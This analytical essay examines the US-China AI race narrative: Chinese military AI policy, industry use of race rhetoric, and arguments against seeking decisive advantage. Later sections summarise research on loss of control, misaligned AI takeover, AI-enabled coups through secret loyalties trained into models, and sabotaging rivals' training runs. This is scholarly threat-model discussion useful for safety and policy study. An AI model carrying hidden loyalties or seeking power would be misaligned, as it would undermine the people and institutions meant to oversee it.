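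China's call for countries not to seek absolute advantage is a significant standard, because it rules out seeking a decisive strategic advantage and applies to China itself. But China addressed the request to "countries" in general and made no pledge that anyone could check.

The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) is right about the point in its headline, but it unfairly dismisses China's policy paper as "gibberish". The parts about human control clearly state that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) described unacceptable weapons very narrowly. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so almost any weapon with an off switch would not count as unacceptable.

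Chinese military authors write enthusiastically about AI. They expect today's warfare, based on information networks, to give way to "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI finds targets, steers unmanned weapons and helps commanders make decisions. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan makes the transition to it a priority for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems.

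Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, found PLA thinkers discussing a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. An army that expects this will struggle to keep a promise of human control, because the officer who can suspend the weapon will be the slowest part of the system. Hegseth's strategy creates the same problem for American officers.

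The Chinese military's AI purchases are more ordinary than the theory. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found orders for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and simulation. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that uses DeepSeek's model to drive itself on combat-support missions. American forces buy similar things. The purchases show that China's military wants to use AI widely, but not that it expects AI to make it invincible.

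### Can both sets of texts be sincere?

*What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, published by the state-run Global Times, responds to alarm about China's military AI by arguing that China uses AI to improve health care and supply chains, while the United States is obsessed with who might challenge it in war. It says this obsession reveals America's own aggressive intentions. The 2017 plan contradicts the article's claim about China. In it, the State Council devoted a whole section to military-civilian integration and said AI should support command, wargaming and weapons.

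There is a better reply in the position paper. Beijing claimed a right to defend itself and proposed limits for everyone, but it never said that it would do without military AI. A government can sincerely want rules that apply to all while arming itself in their absence, as nuclear powers have done for decades.

China's wish to lead in AI is harder to reconcile with its objection to monopolies. Because China is behind, it has a strong interest in rules against monopoly, much as a small company has an interest in antitrust law. Its objection is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it were ahead.

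China dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals that makers of chips, motors and missiles depend on. In October 2025 Beijing announced licensing rules under which officials would examine case by case any sale of rare earths for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. It suspended the rules the next month as part of a trade truce with Trump. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين تدعو لتعزيز التعاون الدولي في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the truce expires in January 2027. Beijing could say that it was only answering American controls. But the rules threatened the AI supply chain with the kind of unilateral measure Beijing had condemned two years earlier, in the one part of that chain where it was strong enough to impose one.

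China's statements on AI also come from several groups with different audiences. Diplomats write for foreign governments, the State Council for officials and companies, and military officers for other officers. Each group may be sincere about its own concerns, but a foreign government would be unwise to assume that the diplomats' position will prevail if the others disagree. Most likely, Chinese leaders sincerely oppose an American monopoly and also sincerely want to lead, but haven't had to decide what they would owe other countries if they did.

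### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

In an essay of September 12, 2026, Amodei called for both American restraint and continued limits on China, which tested these positions. The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, responded with an editorial within a day. Beijing Daily reposted the Chinese text as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Taking aim at China's AI: America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script".

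The editors accepted that AI brings safety risks and could escape human control, and called these problems for all humanity. They objected to the order of Amodei's steps. He would first "choke" China with export controls and his other restrictions, and negotiate a joint slowdown only after the gap had widened. The editors concluded that his real purpose was to preserve Washington's monopoly and shut China out of global governance. They added that China was too large and open a supplier of AI for anyone to exclude, and that trying to do so would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

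The editors' account of the sequence is broadly fair, and so is their suspicion of the terms China would be offered. Their charge that Amodei wants to shut China out of governance is less fair, since his third step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down (The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026)), and the editorial doesn't say whether China would slow down.

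Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Beijing had already replied on distillation, saying that the practice was common in the industry and accusing Washington of double standards, according to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026).

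A third statement that weekend sounded more like the 2017 plan. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a magazine published by China's internet regulator that some countries used talk of national security to restrict others' access to advanced technology. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* quotes him describing AI as a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers. According to The Korea Times, he also feared that hostile forces could use AI to damage China's political and ideological security. Chen was worried about the safety of the Chinese state, while Amodei had a different danger in mind. A botnet that took over the internet would be a threat in both senses.

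Trump feared that the proposed slowdown of American companies would let China overtake the United States, while Chinese editors thought that the chip controls in the same proposal would keep China behind. A version without the controls might have suited Beijing better, but it would have given Trump even more reason to refuse.

Beijing has since softened its tone more than its position. It agreed to the AI dialogue with Washington later that month. On November 18, two days after the United States tightened its chip rules again, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that the region had to choose whether "to open doors or close doors" (Xi (2026), in *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*). Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him calling for deeper cooperation on AI as a source of growth and shared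 prosperity. The next day he asked the region's leaders for a "nondiscriminatory environment" for innovation (Xi (2026), in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*). Xi was repeating the principles of 2023, under which China would get the chips without offering to slow down in return.

### Governments that want independence

On September 1, 2017, six weeks after China released its plan, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. People usually quote this as a threat, but he also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology. He thus presented the advantage as decisive, a monopoly as bad and his own side as generous. He risked little by promising to share, because Russia was far behind in AI and unlikely to lead.

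Most other governments say they want something more modest, "sovereignty", by which they mean that nobody abroad should be able to switch off the AI they depend on. The European Union is paying for large computing centres so that European companies can train models in Europe. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, much of it from Emirati and Canadian investors. Britain's action plan of January 2025 called for the country to be an "AI maker" as well as an "AI taker". India subsidises computing power for its own developers and wants models that work in Indian languages. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are using their money and cheap energy to host large data centres, though they rely on American chips and need the US government's permission to import them.

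Every country could in principle have this kind of independence at once, but only one can be dominant. A government that wants independence therefore needn't claim that its rivals are wicked or that its own victory would benefit humanity. Similarly, France built nuclear weapons in the 1960s because it didn't want its survival to depend on an American president's decision, even though it could never have matched the Soviet Union or the United States.

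Governments that argue for AI sovereignty are in effect assuming that no lead in AI will be decisive. A small nuclear force protects its owner because even a few bombs can destroy cities, however many the other side has, but nobody knows whether second-rate AI would offer similar protection. If the leader's systems could disable everyone else's, a European or Indian model would be no defence.

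## The argument that the race story serves those who tell it

The race narrative presents AI development as a contest, usually between the United States and China, that one side will win. Critics say it has spread largely because it brings the people who tell it contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. Nvidia has a similar commercial reason to encourage governments that want independence in AI, because it sells the chips they need to build their own systems. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI".

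The race story can serve people who tell it honestly. A company that opposes a safety law gets little sympathy if it objects to the expense, but it sounds patriotic if it objects that the law would help China. Few legislators can check that claim, since much of the evidence is either in Chinese or secret. Officials therefore hear much more from people who gain when China looks threatening than from people who would gain from a calmer account. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, described the result to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

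### Where the narrative came from

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to neglect safety. When they wrote the paper in November 2017, research groups were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had published its plan to lead in AI by 2030 a few months earlier. They did not deny this competition. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, which would prompt everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

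Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since hardened his view. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he called the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a fiction that could become self-fulfilling. But Amadori and colleagues quote him conceding that AI may at some point let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely. His claim is therefore mainly about what the two countries are doing now and leaves open what AI might eventually make possible.

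In 2026 he and three co-authors wrote a study of how technology companies had used the narrative, and one of the co-authors summarised it for Transformer. She dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to China's plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher she interviewed, doesn't see the same "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion.

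The language of competition predates China's plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles containing them grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before the plan. The share may have peaked early partly because CSET counted competition between companies as well as between countries.

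CSET also sorted the articles by purpose. Most used race language to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to criticise the idea of a race or to argue for a change in policy. In the United States, those who most often used it to argue for change were in the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits the critics' account fairly well. Abroad, however, the French and Russian governments most often used it to argue for change, and they weren't seeking contracts for American companies. The study can't establish that the narrative began in the West, because it included no Chinese or Russian newspapers.

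### How a matter of survival leaves ordinary politics

Scholars of international relations call it securitization when people successfully present an issue as a matter of survival. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in a 1998 book.

1. A speaker with some authority says that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, such as the nation or its democracy.
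2. The speaker argues that ordinary procedures are too slow to deal with it.
3. An audience with the power to permit exceptional measures, such as a legislature or the voters, accepts the argument.
4. The government then does things that it would normally have to justify at length, such as keeping secrets, spending heavily or setting rules aside.

The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. A country that only imagines an attack will set aside some of its ordinary politics, just as a country under attack should. In their review of academic and policy writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found that securitization largely drives the Cold War comparison, because officials and commentators treat technology with both civilian and military uses as vital to national security.

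A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws shows the power and limits of the race story. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the leader of a technology trade group calling the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand". Normally, legislators would have asked which state laws did more harm than good. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, however, Trump's executive order on national AI policy directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

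Securitization also makes disagreement look like disloyalty. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, claimed that lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Transformer reports a similar effect in China. A Chinese participant at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that America's AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

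Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that developing AI a month faster always does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri thinks this belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. To refute it, he turns from these motives to the three assumptions it requires: that a lead will last, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. Against the second, he argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. His main evidence comes from environmental law, which may be a poor guide because a few months' delay can matter more to an AI developer than to a carmaker.

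Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having. They object to treating it as so valuable that nobody needs to weigh costs against benefits, which governments do for drugs and toxic chemicals. This is the critics' best argument, because it would apply even if everyone who invokes the race were sincere and China were racing as fast as it could.

### Contracts, laws and elections

The most damaging example for OpenAI dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker article cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgment, but OpenAI's emails from that year give it some support, because they show the founders worrying mostly about DeepMind. China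 was certainly the more persuasive rival to raise with intelligence officials, though Altman may have feared both, and the published emails are only a selection.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, but didn't explain its method or compare the total with other companies' submissions. Some of the repetition probably reflects the question, because the White House had asked for advice on a plan for American dominance. OpenAI also invoked China in every policy proposal, including those on data centres and copyright. This is more revealing, because the company would have wanted cheap electricity and free training data even if China had no AI industry.

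Defence companies have more direct reasons to talk about China. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, takes Sankar's remark as a sign that profit drives the supposed arms race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer presents such claims alongside the companies' contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for a 2022 Scale AI deal.

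These figures establish a motive but are weak evidence that the narrative won the contracts. Palantir's $10 billion is a maximum. Wang's July 2023 testimony can't have won an agreement from the previous year. Palantir and Scale AI sell things the Pentagon wants, and might have sold them without mentioning China. To show that the narrative made a difference, critics would need to compare these companies with similar contractors that didn't use it, or find officials who relied on it when they awarded the money.

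Companies have also used the race narrative against legislation. In 2019 the AI Now Institute identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the narrative's loudest proponents. It has since found the narrative among the main arguments against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and an AI accountability bill. Companies that make the same argument against such different laws probably have not carefully worked out how much each one would help China.

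In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, though the campaign may also have influenced him.

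Election spending has since grown much larger. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer, it raised over $100 million to support "the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own. Some of the narrative's proponents also have allies in office. Of the three officials who introduced the AI Action Plan, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI and David Sacks had invested in Palantir and Meta.

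### The same race, opposite policies

Companies that accept the race narrative disagree about what to do, and each tends to favour a policy that suits its business.

| Company | Policy it favours | How the policy would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China | Slows Chinese developers that compete with Claude |
| Nvidia | Sell American technology widely | Gives it more customers for its chips |
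| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules | Makes models cheaper to build |
| Palantir | Dominate in military AI | Increases demand for software it sells |

Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei called selling chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the government should control exports of the most advanced chips, but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. The government also had a financial interest, because it planned to take 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China.

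This pattern strongly suggests that a company's interests affect which policy it argues the race requires. It is weaker evidence that those interests explain the belief in a race, since that belief has also led to policies that cost some of the same industry a great deal. The AI Now Institute acknowledges that restrictions on chip exports left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". If the race narrative existed only to enrich American technology companies, it would be unlikely to lead to restrictions that cut off Nvidia, the most valuable of them, from one of its largest markets.

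### Whether interest makes a warning false

We should put less confidence in a warning when the person giving it stands to gain from it, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. A disinterested expert would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so her warning should raise our estimate to 80%. A contractor who profits from the claim would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so his warning should raise our estimate only to about 54%.

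The contractor's warning that China is racing is nearly worthless as evidence because he has an interest in the claim, but that interest doesn't count against the claim either. Ten such warnings are still weak evidence if all ten speakers profit in the same way or heard the claim from one another. If the contractor said that China was not racing, his statement would deserve close attention because it would go against his own interest.

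Warnings from people who benefit from them have sometimes been false and sometimes true. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union would soon have. Its budget requests couldn't show whether those estimates were right, but satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. In the 1930s, British aircraft makers stood to profit from alarm about German air power, and Germany really was building a large air force.

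Much of the criticism of the race story also comes from people and institutions with interests of their own, but this doesn't make the criticism wrong, just as the interests of those who tell the story don't make it false. Abiri teaches at Peking University, a Chinese state institution. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. That foundation also funded CSET, where several of the people behind Biden's chip controls had worked, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. China's government has an obvious interest in persuading Americans that there is no race, and according to Povolny, it also gains when people exaggerate what DeepSeek has achieved.

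Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* extends the argument about self-interest to people who warn that AI itself is dangerous. It argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The first two effects are plausible. But if praising AI, fearing China and fearing AI all serve technology companies, the fact that a claim serves them is very weak evidence about whether it is true.

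### Conviction or convenience

Some people held these views before they had much to gain from them. Jason Matheny, who helped shape Biden's chip controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* before he launched a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion. Someone who believed his forecast would invest this way, so the fund suggests he was sincere in 2024, though it also gives him a reason not to change his mind.

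Mark Zuckerberg's record looks more like convenience. In 2016, when Facebook, now Meta, hoped to enter the Chinese market, he publicized a jog through Tiananmen Square. Two years later, under pressure from the Senate over a privacy scandal, he warned that regulating technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors. In August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He may have learned something about China between 2016 and 2018, but his opinion changed at the same time as his company's interests.

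Making a sacrifice for a view is better evidence of conviction than holding it early. Anthropic's support for chip controls is weak evidence because Nvidia loses the sales. Its decision in September 2025 to stop serving Chinese-owned companies is stronger evidence because it gave up paying customers, although the decision also made it harder for Chinese developers to copy its models. Amodei's proposal for legal speed limits would bind Anthropic too, but critics can reply that a company near the front has less to lose from a rule that keeps everyone in place.

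Private documents would help more, especially any in which a company's staff estimated how a law would affect China before its lobbyists said the effect would be disastrous. Researchers could also compare what a company tells different governments. A company that warned Washington about China but told Brussels only about jobs and growth would be fitting its arguments to its audience, though it might still believe all of them.

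A company's response to Chinese regulation would also help show whether China is its real reason for opposing safety tests. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to put public chatbots through a security assessment and register them with the government. Officials look largely for forbidden political content, but the process still takes time and money. A company that opposes safety testing only because of China should be able to explain why these rules haven't already put the United States ahead. It should also drop its objection if China adopts safety tests as strict as the ones it opposes at home.

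## The argument that nobody should seek a decisive advantage

Trying to be first in AI may be a mistake even if every company and government that tries is sincere. People who argue this usually accept much of what advocates of racing believe, including that superintelligence may come soon and could let one state dominate all the others, but they think these beliefs are reasons to hold back.

### Three dangers on the way to winning

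Katzke and Futerman assume, as they say the case for racing does, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. They don't defend either assumption, but conclude that if both hold, a state would have to get through three dangers in turn to win.

An American project to gain a decisive advantage would have to avoid a war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It could use hackers or conventional weapons and bet that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this risk and reject them all.

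- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- It might keep the project secret. But the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might think they could still win. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

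Better security against spies would help preserve the American lead, but it would give China more reason to attack, because China could no longer narrow the gap by stealing American models. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to military conflict, though players in a game risk nothing by fighting.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it is more likely if the advantage is decisive. A system would have to improve extremely fast to overpower rivals whose own AI is nearly as good. Methods that controlled one version might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. The leading state might instead pull ahead gradually, but its rivals would see the danger coming and have time to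 steal the technology or intervene.

Finally, the state would have to prevent whoever controlled the system from seizing power, because they would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country.

This argument works only against people who expect the advantage to be decisive. Trump's AI Action Plan doesn't claim that it would be, so the plan's defenders could reject the argument's first assumption. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But anyone who answers their argument by denying that the advantage would be decisive also gives up the main reason for urgency.

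### How AI could make a coup easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. As in Anthropic's account of tyranny, AI could do the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part. This danger bears on the case for racing because its advocates often present an American victory as a victory for democracy.

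Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which armies and ministries would buy without knowing. If those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

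Preventing exclusive access to the most capable systems conflicts directly with seeking a decisive advantage. A project that is years ahead of China is probably also years ahead of the courts, Congress and the press. Davidson and his colleagues want several institutions to share access to these systems, independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup. But a government that fears foreign spies will be tempted to let as few people as possible see its most advanced work.

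Katzke and Futerman's view that a successful American project would probably undermine liberal democracy is plausible but too confident. Congress already oversees secret intelligence programmes, though imperfectly, and it could require a superintelligence project to admit judges and legislators while keeping foreign agents out. But even a moderate chance of a coup makes an American victory less valuable, including to Americans.

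Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a more radical objection in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the companies and countries racing to build AGI would not gain the power that each believes it would steward best, because AGI would "absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He proposes that governments prevent AI systems from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build powerful tools for medicine and science.

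If Aguirre is right, it hardly matters who wins. But his claim depends on superhuman systems being uncontrollable by nature, which is a main point of disagreement among researchers. Davidson and his colleagues' argument is harder to rebut, because the coups they describe could happen even if AI did exactly what its controllers wanted, and some would require it to.

### What safety research would leave unsolved

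Advocates of racing often hope that researchers can solve the alignment problem, making AI systems do what people intend, and that the winner could then use its power safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that alignment would deal directly with only one of five catastrophic risks. (They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad.) It would prevent misaligned AI from taking over. It would not by itself prevent these other catastrophes:

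- a group deliberately misusing AI that obeys it
- a country starting a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- a series of smaller disruptions weakening society until it collapses
- companies and governments gradually handing control to AI because they fear falling behind competitors that do so.

People would have to deal with these risks partly through laws, treaties and new institutions. AI might help them deliberate, but it can't quickly make governments trust each other. A faster race therefore leaves less time for the work that AI is least able to speed up.

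Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the claim that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. If racing doubled the speed of AI progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before the next one replaced it. Much of safety researchers' work consists of testing whether a system is too dangerous to develop further. Those tests are far less useful to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

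This is a strong objection to racing, but it supports a slower pace better than an indefinite halt. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about today's dangers from the models of 2023, they might not have learned much more by studying those models for extra years.

### An illustrative comparison of racing and restraint

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these dangers affect the choice between racing and restraint. Victory by a contestant who would use power well scores 1, a rival's victory scores *v*, and loss of control scores 0. If the good contestant races, the risk of loss of control is 20%, and the contestant's chance of winning if control is not lost is 80%. Restraint lowers the risk to 10% and the chance of winning to 50%.

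- Racing scores 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*).
- Restraint scores 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*).

Racing is better only if *v* is below about 0.66, so the good contestant should race if a rival's victory would be half as good as its own, but not if it would be three-quarters as good.

Now suppose *v* is 0.5. Racing scores 0.72 and restraint 0.675, but racing comes out ahead only because we assumed that the good contestant would use its victory perfectly. If there is a real chance that power would corrupt it, or that a faction would seize control, its victory might deserve a score of only 0.7. Restraint then scores 0.54 and racing 0.528. The good contestant should not race in this example, even though it is still clearly better than its rival.

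The calculation also leaves out war. If the good contestant's score is again 1, and racing adds a risk of a war as bad as loss of control, racing is no longer the better choice once that risk exceeds 6.25%.

Restraint might also lead to an outcome in which nobody dominates. Suppose this outcome has a one in three chance if nobody loses control, and has a score of 0.9. Restraint then scores 0.72, the same as racing, without any risk of war included in the calculation.

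The argument for restraint depends on restraint making AI safer. If the risk of losing control of AI is 20% whether or not developers race, racing is better whenever the good contestant's victory would be better than its rival's. People can therefore agree about how bad the Chinese government is and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how much a slower pace would reduce the risk.

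### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would choose to race. The government thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A government concerned only with its own survival would take the 10% risk. But it would have no reason to race if an agreement could bring the chance that China builds superintelligence well below 10%.

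Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum work towards a similar conclusion by changing the scores in the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing.

| Outcome for one side | Advocates' view | Revised view |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

They lower the score for a mutual race because of the added risks, and the score for racing alone because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They say these two changes are enough to stop racing from being the dominant strategy. That is true only in a strict sense, because racing would still never leave a side worse off. With those changes alone, a side would do better by racing if its rival raced, and would score 3 either way if its rival held back. The argument therefore depends heavily on their last change, which raises the score for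 mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation brings benefits of its own.

On the revised scores, a side does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman use more extreme scores: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these scores, a chance of just over 11% is enough. If racing alone scored 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%. The scores are not real-world estimates, but they show that a government needs less trust in its rival if it thinks that even winning the race would be dangerous.

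The argument will affect what governments do only if they believe this. An official who agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins would give being the only side to race a very high score, and would want much stronger assurances about China than Katzke and Futerman consider necessary.

### Can anyone verify restraint?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also opposes a bid for an AI monopoly, but argues that a moratorium would fail because governments could not verify it or count on rivals to reciprocate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged the United States to stay ahead of China, and Wang ran a defence contractor when the paper came out. Because both men had reasons to favour an American monopoly, their opposition to it deserves some extra weight.

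Katzke and Futerman reply that verification can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating visible enough to keep each side's confidence above the necessary level. They draw on research into why arms control is rare, which finds that inspections thorough enough to confirm a country's compliance may also reveal its military secrets. Agreements work best for weapons that look different from civilian goods and are separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a country could keep these separate from its military computing.

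This argument was more convincing when Katzke and Futerman made it in December 2024 than it is now. The companies trying to build superintelligence also sell their models to the public and use them to help develop the next ones, so an inspector might struggle to tell a forbidden project from a company's ordinary work. Katzke and Futerman admit that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

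Aguirre would limit the compute that developers may use for training and running AI, and build some of the limits into the chips. A few companies make the specialised hardware, so governments could enforce the limits through them. But enforcement would be easier for new chips than for the millions already in use, and a limit strict enough for today's methods might be too loose once methods improve.

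The verification objection currently succeeds against a broad ban on superintelligence, because Washington and Beijing have no agreed system that would let either be confident of the other's compliance. The objection doesn't justify racing in the meantime, because governments could develop such a system before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development. Even someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today might want governments to be able to impose one.

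### What if a rival races anyway?

A rival might also break an agreement, or refuse to make one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to follow. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

That is probably true, but a country has to plan for a rival that does race. If the rival in the illustrative comparison races regardless, the good contestant's restraint might leave it with a 20% chance of winning without reducing the 20% risk of loss of control. Racing would then be better for any *v* below 1. The reciprocity objection therefore succeeds against holding back alone and indefinitely.

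The objection that a rival would seek a decisive advantage anyway fails if a country offers to hold back only for as long as the rival does too. The country could keep its researchers and chips, watch for signs that the rival was racing ahead, and resume work if it saw any. The main risk is that it would notice too late, which is serious if a few months' lead could be decisive and small if it couldn't.

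Chinese strategists could also raise this objection, since Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" gives them much the same reason to doubt American restraint as Americans have to doubt China's.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of restraint that doesn't depend on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to an AI monopoly, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state expected this, none would try to gain one. A rival could begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them only if everything else failed.

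This is both a prediction about what states will do and a proposal for managing it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the prediction in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower "would remain passive" while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. Historical cases only partly support this. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, and decided against it. A state might be even more reluctant to attack data centres in a country that already had a large nuclear arsenal.

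To make deterrence more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that could distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary uses of AI. These measures would help, but the inspections would face many of the same difficulties as those under a moratorium. A government that can't tell whether its rival is observing a moratorium will also find it hard to know when to attack.

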